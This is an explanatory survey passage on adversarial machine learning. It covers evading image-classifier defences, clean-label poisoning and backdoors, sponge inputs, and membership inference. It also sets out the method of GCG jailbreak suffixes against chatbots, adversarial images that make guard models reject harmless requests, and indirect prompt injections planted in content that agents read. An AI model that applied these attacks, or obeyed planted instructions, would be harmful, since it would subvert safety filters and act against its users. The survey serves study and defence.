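Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like marks on a thermometer. A value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Such a staircase has no useful slope. The attackers ran the real staircase forwards to get the model's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when they worked backwards to compute the gradient. They used the same trick on defences that clean up an image with a function $g$ before the classifier $f$ sees it. Since cleaning barely changes the image, the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that $g$ does nothing:

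$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the classifier alone, taken at the cleaned image. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. This attack worked against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more typical ones.

Another defence resized each image by a random amount and added random padding. A gradient computed for one random draw is misleading for the next, so the attackers averaged gradients over many draws, as Athalye's group had done for the toy turtle. The defence's designers had called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible".

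| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

In each of these tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, or about 8/255. Defense-GAN, which also uses a generative model to clean images, was the one defence that partly survived. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST digits.

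### Writing the defence into the threat model

Athalye and colleagues turned these failures into recommendations for threat models. Their attacker knows the weights and the whole defence. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker knows how it draws the random values but not which values will come up. They accept that the weights may be secret in some threat models, but they think that in any compelling one the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. They also reject limits on computing power, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

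The Berkeley researchers' attacker knew the learning algorithm, and an adaptive attacker also knows the defence. The attack begins after the defender has fixed every detail, and if the defender then changes anything, the test has to start again.

Athalye's group also recommend reporting the result of the best attack on each image. Suppose one attack fools the model on the first two of four images and another fools it on the last two. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 0%.

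They also list five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack works better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker.

Each sign means an attack is doing worse than it should. Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs before anyone broke it. In its original evaluation, it had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from another model.

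Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Athalye's group had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic's group argue that they are therefore unreliable for defences that add random noise to a network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes another check, which tracks the loss as the input moves along the gradient. The loss rises quickly and stays high on an undefended model, but rises much less on a truly robust one.

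### Thirteen more defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and got past every one. In most cases accuracy under attack fell to that of a model without the defence. They shared their results with the designers, and every group confirmed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply to the first message.

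The defences had failed even though nearly all their designers had tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Others had chosen a loss function that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so the model could still classify the image with the highest loss correctly. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Against several defences that try to detect adversarial examples, they altered the input until the network's internal representation of it matched that of a real image from another class.

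One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose, two years after the ICLR study had warned against such designs. It sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero, so a tiny change to the input makes the predictions change abruptly.

Tramèr's group broke all thirteen defences it examined, but this doesn't show that every published defence is worthless. The group reported every defence it selected, but it chose each to illustrate a different idea, so the set isn't a random sample. It also says that some of the techniques might help in another form. Its main conclusion is that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. The reliability of a robustness figure therefore depends on the effort put into the attack, and designers have little incentive to break their own work.

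The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* found in 2025 that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in the text it reads.

### Adversarial training

The two remaining defences from ICLR 2018 were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye's group could not disprove what their designers had claimed. The stronger one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, chooses the parameters $\theta$ that solve

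$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big]$$

The inner part stands for the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\ell$ most while keeping each of the $N$ pixel values within $\epsilon$ of the original. The outer part stands for the developer, who adjusts the parameters to make this worst loss as small as possible on average. In practice, training alternates between the two:

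1. Take a batch of training images. For each, start from a random point within the budget.
2. Run several steps of an iterative gradient sign attack, known as projected gradient descent.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then go on to the next batch.

The search in step 2 has to be strong. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes what can go wrong when developers save time by using a one-step attack. The network can reach a low training loss by becoming robust, or through unintended gradient masking, where its gradient changes so that the attack produces harmless images.

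Papernot's experiments with substitutes show signs of gradient masking. His group trained a digit classifier on one-step examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples made directly on the classifier fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples made on a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. The attacker who knew less did better, which is one of Athalye's warning signs. Training on multi-step examples avoids much of the problem but takes more computing power, according to *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019).

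Madry's networks classified 47% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly when Athalye's group attacked them with a perturbation budget of 0.031, and over 70% with half that budget. An ordinary network gets about 95% of unaltered photos right and almost none under this attack. Crawford's 61.6% in 2026 came from different networks and attacks, so it is only a rough sign of progress. More than a third of the slightly altered photos were still misclassified.

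Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. One likely reason is that they give up the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The protection depends on the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on small changes to every pixel gives limited protection when an attacker measures the size of the change differently. Adversarial training can also make membership inference easier.

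### What a certificate covers

Testing a model against attacks can only give an upper bound on its robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a given budget can succeed.

The toy spam filter shows how this works. Its score is $z = 2x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 1$, and it blocks a message when $z$ is above zero. If the spammer may change each word count by at most $\epsilon$, they can lower the score by at most $3.5\epsilon$, which is the budget $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A message with "free" three times and no "meeting" scores 5. With a budget of one, the spammer can lower the score to 1.5 by removing one "free" and adding one "meeting". The filter therefore blocks every version the spammer could send, which can be proved without trying any attacks. With a budget of two, the score can fall to −2,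 so the guarantee no longer holds.

Neural networks have many nonlinear layers, so the worst case is much harder to calculate. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that every attempt to prove a bound had needed approximations. If an approximation overestimates the attacker's power, the certificate is still valid, but it may cover a smaller budget than the network can withstand.

A certificate of this kind guarantees that an input's label will stay the same under every change of a stated type and size. It does not guarantee that the label is correct. It also doesn't cover larger changes or changes of another kind, so Gilmer's objection to small budgets applies here too. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people sometimes assume certified defences are safe from adaptive attacks, and gives the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues as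 a counterexample. No attack can succeed within the terms of a correct proof, so an adaptive attacker has to look for changes that the proof doesn't cover.

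## Later attacks that grew out of adversarial examples

The search for an adversarial example needs an objective, a gradient with respect to the input and a limit on how much the input can change. The same search can be used on models other than image classifiers and for goals other than a wrong label. From 2018 on, researchers used it to tamper with training data, waste a service's computing power, set off false alarms in safety filters and control language models.

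### Poison with correct labels

To use an adversarial example, an attacker has to alter the input, and often they cannot. For example, a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email cannot edit that email, and guards at a staffed entrance may not let a visitor wear patterned glasses. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) used such cases to motivate an attack that changes the training data instead of the input.

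Their attacker knows the network's parameters but not its training data, and has no control over the labels. The attacker picks a target image $t$ that the network should get wrong and a base image $b$ from the class they want it to receive. They then compute a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. The first term makes the poison's list match the target's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the base image, so a person who checks it gives it the base label. Once the network has trained on the poison, it tends to give the unaltered target that label too.

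The classifier with the score $x_1 + 20x_2$ shows why such a poison exists. A base image at (1, 0) scores 1, and a target at (−1, 0) scores −1. Lowering the base image's second feature by 0.1 hardly changes the image but brings its score to −1, so a last layer that receives only the score must give it the same label as the target. A real last layer receives thousands of numbers per image, so it can change the labels of images with features like the target's and keep the labels of most others.

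Shafahi and colleagues relate their poisoning attack to adversarial examples. A network that has not trained on the poison would misclassify it as the target's class, so the poison is an adversarial example with a correct label. Training on it resembles adversarial training, with the side effect of changing the class the network assigns to the target.

In the first test, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of Inception-v3 to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photos. One poison image caused the intended misclassification in all 1,099 attempts, and accuracy on other photos fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They attribute the 100% success rate to the layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), which let it fit every image, including the poison.

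Retraining every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network made a single poison fail, because the early layers adjusted until the poison no longer resembled the target. Blending a faint copy of the target into each poison and using 50 of them worked in about 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog. The same method worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplane targets and 70% of the airplanes the network was least sure about.

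These were white-box attacks on pretrained networks. Later work removed both conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) presented poisons that transfer to classifiers the attacker does not know, and *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated clean-label poisoning on networks that the victim trains from scratch.

Backdoors are a parallel development from 2017. In a typical version, the attacker adds images with a special pattern and a false label to the training set, and the network learns to give that label to any input with the pattern. The attacker does not need to search for a perturbation. But, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, the attacker has to alter the input at test time and usually needs some control over the labels. Clean-label poisoning requires neither, so in that respect it is closer to the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. But the accuracy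 test that caught the dictionary emails would miss a poison that changes the result for only one image.

### Inputs that are expensive to process

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues observed in *Sponge Examples* (2020) that research on machine-learning attacks had focused on integrity or confidentiality and neglected availability. They turned the Berkeley group's 2010 idea of overloading a filter into an attack on neural networks and measured its effects. A sponge example is an input that makes a model use as much time or energy as possible.

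The attack works because two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare 16-letter word may become 4 tokens, and with one typing mistake it may become 7. A translation model also does more work for every token it writes, so an input that triggers a very long translation takes a lot of computation. In image networks, many units output zero, and some hardware skips the multiplications by zero. An image that activates more units leaves fewer multiplications to skip.

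For images, a white-box attacker can use L-BFGS, the optimizer from Szegedy's first attack, to make the units' outputs as large as possible across all layers. Text offers no smooth gradient, so the group used a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a pool of random inputs.
2. Run each one and measure its time or energy use.
3. Keep the most expensive 10%.
4. Combine parts of these inputs, change some words at random and return to step 2.

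A black-box attacker can run the same procedure by timing the replies. The table shows how much energy a graphics processor used on inputs of length 15, relative to ordinary text of the same length.

| Task | Random text | White-box sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.06 times | 1.11 times |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 3.15 times | 8.89 times |
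| Translating English to French | 2.72 times | 4.32 times |
| Translating English to German | 1.36 times | 30.81 times |

The often-repeated factor of 30 describes the worst cases, mostly in translation. The effect was weaker on image models. Sponge examples made for one translation model and sent unchanged to others raised time and energy use about two- to threefold.

The group also attacked Microsoft's Azure translator without knowing its design. With inputs of only 50 characters, the longest response time rose from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The experiments took around 200,000 queries, and the group assumed no rate limit. Limiting queries, or capping the work done per request as the group recommends, would make the attack much harder.

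Later researchers pursued the same goal through other entry points. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) tampers with training so that the finished model uses extra energy on every input. The attacker needs to control only a few model updates, which is possible, for instance, when a company outsources its training. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) attacks spiking networks, which compute with discrete pulses, using both universal sponge inputs and ones made for a single sample. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), white-box versions each target a precisely defined environment or a specific kind of model, so a result on one system is weak evidence about another.

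### Harmless images that a safety filter rejects

Many services place a guard model in front of an AI assistant to check the user's image and text and label the request safe or unsafe. Most attacks on these models try to get harmful content through. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to make guard models block harmless requests, much like the unscrupulous merchant in the Berkeley threat model.

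Their attacker slightly alters ordinary photos and posts them online. Other people download the photos and upload them to an image editor or a question-answering service, where the guard model rejects the request. The attacker knows the guard model's weights but not what users will write, so the perturbation has to work with any text. For a photo $x$ and a sample user request $T$, the attacker minimizes

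$$-\log P(\text{unsafe} \mid x+\delta,\, T) \;-\; \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, z_j)/\tau}\Big)$$

subject to a limit on every pixel. The first term makes the answer "unsafe" likely. In the second, $f$ is the part of the guard model that encodes images, the $z_j$ are its encodings of $N$ images that really do break the rules, and $\cos$ measures how similar two encodings are. This term pulls the harmless photo's encoding towards those of forbidden images. The constants $\lambda$ and $\tau$ set its weight and how strongly it favours the nearest ones. The optimizer is projected gradient descent, the iterative method from adversarial training.

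With a budget of 8/255, the attack made Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, reject 78.4% of altered photos from one collection when they came with realistic new requests. A comparison attack that optimized only for the answer "unsafe" had a 95.2% success rate with the requests used in the search, but 64.3% with new ones. Shi and colleagues call the threat unexplored, although the comparison attack came from earlier work on making models refuse. JPEG compression cut the new attack's success rate to 71.2% and smoothing to 61.4%, so routine image processing is a weak defence.

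Across four guard models, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack worked 76% to 86% of the time on the model it targeted and less than 4% of the time on the others. The group sees this low transfer as an advantage for a company that wants to disrupt a rival's filter without affecting its own. It also means the attack, as tested, threatens open-weight filters far more than private ones. But this study used only four source models, and the deepfake tests showed that an attacker can gain a lot by trying many.

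Small perturbations also have a plausible purpose in this attack, because people will not share a photo that looks damaged. But users never see the original, so the photo only has to look ordinary, and larger changes might work just as well. In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, this attacker must avoid suspicion.

### One phrase for every text

Researchers could not apply the pixel methods directly to language because an attacker cannot change a word by 1% or add one invisibly. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of tokens that causes a chosen error when attached to any text. They describe it as a text version of the universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools an image classifier on many images.

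If $t$ is a text from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, $t_{adv}$ the trigger and $\tilde{y}$ the output the attacker wants, the search solves

$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv};\, t))\big]$$

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the embedding. They then estimate how much the loss would change if another token took its place:

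$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

Here $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e'$ is a candidate's. Suppose the gradient is (−1, 2) and the current embedding is (0, 0). A candidate at (1, 0) gives −1, one at (0, −1) gives −2 and one at (1, 1) gives +1, so the attacker picks the candidate at (0, −1). The fast gradient sign method uses the same straight-line approximation, but here the attacker must choose from a fixed vocabulary.

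Adding three words to positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy on the sentences that do follow from about 90% to below 2%. The search for these added words, called triggers, used two models, and a third model lost as much accuracy as those two.

Triggers transferred less evenly between models in reading comprehension. One trigger for "why" questions made the attacked model give the attacker's answer 31.6% of the time and a different model 49.7% of the time. For "who" questions, the figures were 48.3% and 4.2%. Wallace and colleagues also used the triggers to study the models and found that some of the most effective words matched known biases in the training data. This fits what Ilyas and colleagues argued about non-robust features.

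### Optimized suffixes against chatbots

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and users got around this with hand-written jailbreaks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the process. Their attack leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, which usually looks like gibberish. The goal is to make the chatbot begin with a phrase that agrees to the request, because a reply that starts this way usually continues. If $x_{1:n}$ is the full input and $x^*$ the agreeing phrase of $H$ tokens, the loss is

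$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^*_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient at each step to list promising replacements for every token in the suffix, then tests a random sample of them on the model and keeps the best. It draws on the same token-replacement method as Wallace's search. To make the suffix work on many requests and models, Zou's group summed the losses over 25 requests and several open models, much as Liu and Chen had attacked several image networks at once.

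"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reports that one suffix made for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of harmful requests that the search had not used. The paper also tests its suffixes on commercial chatbots with 388 requests. One of the success rates it reports for those tests counts an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked.

| Chatbot in 2023 | Request alone | One suffix made on four open models | Any suffix |
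|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the rates on the GPT models were high because Vicuna, their main source model, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Vicuna may therefore have worked like the substitute models in Papernot's attack, although nobody had trained it for that purpose. Running the search for too long made a suffix overfit its source models and transfer less well.

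These transfer rates are out of date. *Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports that suffixes that worked on several open models failed completely on versions of the same models with a small set of extra trained weights. That test covers an attacker who has only the original model. *GPT-Red*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, says that suffix optimization often needs white-box access and many queries and has difficulty transferring to new models. Suffix search remains useful against open models, but published attacks on the strongest commercial systems now rely more on language models that write and revise ordinary sentences.

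### Text planted for an assistant to read

A jailbreak usually comes from the user, while in an indirect prompt injection a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that an assistant reads while working for someone else. Indirect prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or bank transfers.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, state their threat model in full:

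| Part | Threat model of Hofer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent take specific actions that the user did not request |
| Knowledge | The system's design, including its prompt templates and tools, and either the user's exact task or only the kind of task |
| Access | The model's weights and gradients, or only its text replies to queries |
| What the attacker can change | Outside content that the agent will retrieve, but not the user's message or the developer's instructions |
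| Success | The attacker's actions took place, as shown by the state of the accounts and files afterwards |

The assumption that the attacker knows the system follows Kerckhoffs's principle, as in the Berkeley papers. The table contains no perturbation budget. The attacker may write anything, but only in certain places, which resembles the limit on an adversarial patch.

The objective carries over from suffix attacks. The attacker looks for text $x_{adv}$ that makes a desired output $y^*$ as likely as possible after the system has combined it with everything else:

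$$\max_{x_{adv}} \; P_\theta\big(y^* \mid C(x_{fixed},\, x_{adv})\big)$$

Here $x_{fixed}$ is the part the attacker cannot change, and $C$ inserts the planted text into it. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to this problem and compared it with TAP, a black-box attack. In TAP, one language model writes the text, another scores the agent's reaction, and the search continues from the better attempts. They compared the attacks on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems.

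On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time, or 30% when the attacker had four independent attempts. Text optimized on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues conclude that query access to the target still matters.

*GPT-Red*, by OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), uses a more restricted attacker. The attacker can change a single tool response or a few ordinary files and has a limited number of queries, but often sees the probabilities of the agent's tokens. This attacker would count as black-box in both papers, but sees more than the one in Hofer's version.

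### Adversarial example or misplaced trust

Researchers disagree about whether an indirect prompt injection is an adversarial example. One view is that the model interprets the planted text correctly but fails to separate instructions from data. As Hofer and colleagues explain, software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved text into a single sequence. Special markers show which part is which, but the model processes all of them in the same way. The planted text can be a clear command that the model would be right to follow if the user had given it.

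TAP's success with readable commands is only weak evidence for this account, because Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower success rate to an unstable search with limited computing power.

The case for calling it an adversarial example rests partly on the shared mathematics, since the attacker searches for an input that produces a chosen wrong output. Experiments in *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) add more direct evidence. Their target, Laya, writes no text and only chooses between listed options, such as "positive" or "neutral". They measured how often an added sentence made the released model switch from a correct answer to the attacker's option:

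| Added sentence | Switched to the attacker's option |
|---|---|
| Command that names the option | 66.0% |
| Harmless remark that mentions the option | 40.4% |
| Statement that the option is wrong | 31.9% |
| Command that names no option | 5.2% |

The first row shows the best of five commands. A command alone did almost nothing, but casually mentioning the option often worked, so much of the effect looks like an irrelevant feature changing the label. In another version of the model, inserting invisible characters, with no instruction, made 72% of the right answers wrong, and no rule about whose instructions to follow would prevent those errors.

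Khan and P tested one family of small models on 566 synthetic items with labels written by language models, so the results may not apply to a large assistant. They also cite studies of a hosted model of the same type, in which one added sentence changed the decision in only 1.8% and 12.1% of cases. The command that named the option worked better than the casual mention, which suggests that instructions still had some effect.

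The two accounts explain different parts of the attack. Mixing instructions with data allows planted text to act as a command, and adversarial search finds wording that gets past the model's training. A boundary that the model cannot cross, such as software that blocks unapproved payments, would stop a planted command to send money whatever its wording, but not edits that make the model misread a document. Training on attacks can reduce both problems, but perhaps not equally. When Khan and P trained Laya on some kinds of attack, the success rate of unfamiliar sentence attacks fell from 33% to 3%, while that of character edits fell only from 25% to 20%.

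OpenAI's approach combines the two accounts. It trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives the developer's and user's instructions priority over text from tools. Because the model learns this separation, an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a language model that writes injections, against models that learn to resist them, and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. This has the same structure as Madry's adversarial training, with a language model in place of the gradient search. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and that it found more attacks than human testers did. It also says that robustness remains "far from solved".

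## How membership inference works

Membership inference began in genetics, eight years before researchers tried it on trained classifiers. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) studied how to tell whether one person's DNA is present in a forensic sample of many people's DNA. They pointed out that their method also works on totals from medical research. Groups that look for genes linked to a disease often publish only totals for all their volunteers, partly to hide individual data.

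### One person among many genomes

The method uses positions in the genome where people carry one of two variants, A or B. Everyone has two copies of each position, so a person's share of A is 0, 0.5 or 1. For each position $j$, the analyst computes

$$D_j = |Y_j - \text{Pop}_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

where $Y_j$ is the person's share of A, $M_j$ is the share in the mixture, and $\text{Pop}_j$ is the share in a reference population with similar ancestry. $D_j$ is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the population.

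A single position gives almost no evidence of whether a person is in the mixture. Suppose 30% of the copies in the population are A and the person has two A copies. In a mixture of 100 people with equal amounts of DNA, this person's presence raises the expected share of A from 0.30 to 0.307, so $D_j$ is 0.007 on average. Chance differences among the other 99 people typically move the share by about 0.033, nearly five times as much. But averaging over 50,000 independent positions reduces the chance variation more than 200-fold, while the person's own small contributions don't cancel out because they are in the same direction.

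Homer and colleagues tested this on mixtures of DNA from known people. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone who was present, with no false positives, even when each person contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. Using 50,000 positions worked as well as using about 500,000. However, each test included only about 40 people outside the mixture, too few to show whether the false positive rate was as low as one in a thousand. In mixtures of two people, close relatives of the contributors also scored high.

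### Why membership alone can be harmful

The analyst needs the person's genome before starting, but can still learn that the person belongs to the group, whose members may have something in common. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that recommends drug doses for a disease. If its developers trained it on patients with that disease, anyone who learns that a person's clinical record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis.

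Hu, Salcic and colleagues report in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats membership inference as a violation of confidentiality. They also cite legal scholars who think the attack makes models more likely to count as personal data under European privacy law. But the harm depends on the data. Nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a particular frog photo was in CIFAR-10, which researchers use because it is convenient.

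A model can also reveal things about people whose data it wasn't trained on. If it shows that a visible trait is associated with a genetic risk, anyone can infer a higher risk for everyone with that trait. Shokri and colleagues argue that a developer can't prevent this, because a useful model has to find patterns that hold for the whole population. They therefore ask what a model reveals about members of its training data beyond what it reveals about other people from the same population.

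### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, made this question precise by describing a game between a challenger and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use a version that runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set from a population of records and trains a model on it.
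2. The challenger flips a fair coin. For heads, they pick a record from the training set. For tails, they draw a new record from the population.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label. They can query the model and draw records of their own from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record is a member.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. To measure how much better an attack does, Yeom and colleagues define its advantage as the true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). An attack that flags 70% of members and 30% of non-members has an advantage of 0.4 and is right 70% of the time.

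The rules of the game are generous to the attacker, who has the complete record and similar data, and knows that half of the challenge records come from the training data. This suits a developer who wants to know how much a model could leak, but a high score doesn't mean that an outsider could do as well.

### Shadow models

The attack by Shokri and colleagues needs only black-box access with confidence scores. It relies on the fact that classifiers often respond differently to records they trained on. An attacker can't see what this difference looks like in the target, because they don't know which records are members, so they study it in shadow models whose training data they chose themselves:

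1. Collect or generate records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different samples of these records, if possible with the same algorithm or commercial service that produced the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it did not train on. Store the confidence scores and mark them "in" or "out".
4. For each class, train an attack model, which is a classifier that takes a list of confidence scores and predicts "in" or "out".
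5. Send the record in question to the target and give the returned scores to the attack model for the record's class.

A shadow model only has to respond to its own training records the way the target responds to the records it was trained on. Unlike a substitute model, it does not have to copy the target's decisions.

Step 1, getting the shadow data, may be the hardest. An attacker without real data can sample each feature separately from published statistics or generate records by querying the target. In the second method, they start from a random record, change some features, and keep the change if the target becomes more confident in a chosen class. Once the target classifies a record confidently, they add it to the shadow data. The researchers generated 30,000 records this way, using an average of 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million in total. This method probably wouldn't work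 for large photos, because there are too many possible images to search.

The researchers tested the attack on models trained by Google's and Amazon's services, which built them from customers' data without revealing the type of model. For one dataset, the models sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles based on which of 600 products they had bought. Each model was trained on 10,000 records, and half of the records used to test the attack were members of the training set. For a typical class, 94% of the records that the attack flagged as members were members for Google's model, compared with 74% for Amazon's model with default settings. The attack also found nearly all the members, so it must have wrongly flagged about 6% of non-members for Google and about 35% for Amazon.

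Without real data, the attack on Google's model had a precision (the share of flagged records that are members) of about 90% when the attacker used the target model to generate records, and 80% when they sampled records from statistics about the data. But the attack using records generated from the target found only 53% of the members and did badly on classes with few training records.

A second dataset covered hospital stays in Texas, including injuries, diagnoses and procedures. Google's service trained a model on it to predict which of the 100 most common procedures was a patient's main one. The attack's precision was above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20. This result is more worrying than the one for shoppers, despite the lower precision, because membership in a hospital's records is sensitive.

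| Model from Google's service | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

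Random guessing would give a precision of 50%. On the purchase data, the attack improved as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training data much better than new data from the same population.

The researchers also tried defences on networks they trained themselves. Returning only the predicted label reduced the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66% on purchases and from 83% to 73% on hospital stays. The attack still worked because the networks made different kinds of mistakes on members and non-members. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduced the attack's accuracy on purchases to 77% and raised the network's test accuracy from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but lowered test accuracy to 63%.

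### Flagging records with a low loss

Yeom and colleagues showed that an attacker can often infer membership without shadow models. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker queries the target model once, computes its loss on the record in question, and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. They set the threshold to the model's average training loss, which developers often publish.

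This simple attack came fairly close to the precision of shadow models on the image datasets that Shokri and colleagues had used. Its precision was 69% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72% to 74% for shadow models, and 87% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, compared with over 99%. Both attacks found more than 99% of the members. The comparison is approximate because the two groups trained their own networks.

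An even simpler attack shows exactly how overfitting leads to leakage. The attacker answers "member" whenever the model's label is correct. The true-positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data, so

$$\text{advantage} = \text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}$$

Google's 100-class purchase model had 99.9% training accuracy and 65.9% test accuracy, a gap of 34 points. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels, and guesses that a record was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly, is therefore right 67% of the time. Any classifier with a large gap between training and test accuracy leaks membership in this way. Confidence scores can reveal much more. The shadow attack, which uses them, had a precision of 93.5%, while the label-only rule would have a precision of only 60%.

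### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues objected to the way researchers had measured these attacks, because an attack can beat chance overall and still fail to identify members reliably. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy on 25,000 photos and used another 25,000 as non-members. The loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, where it should be most certain of membership. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly labeled every photo a non-member.

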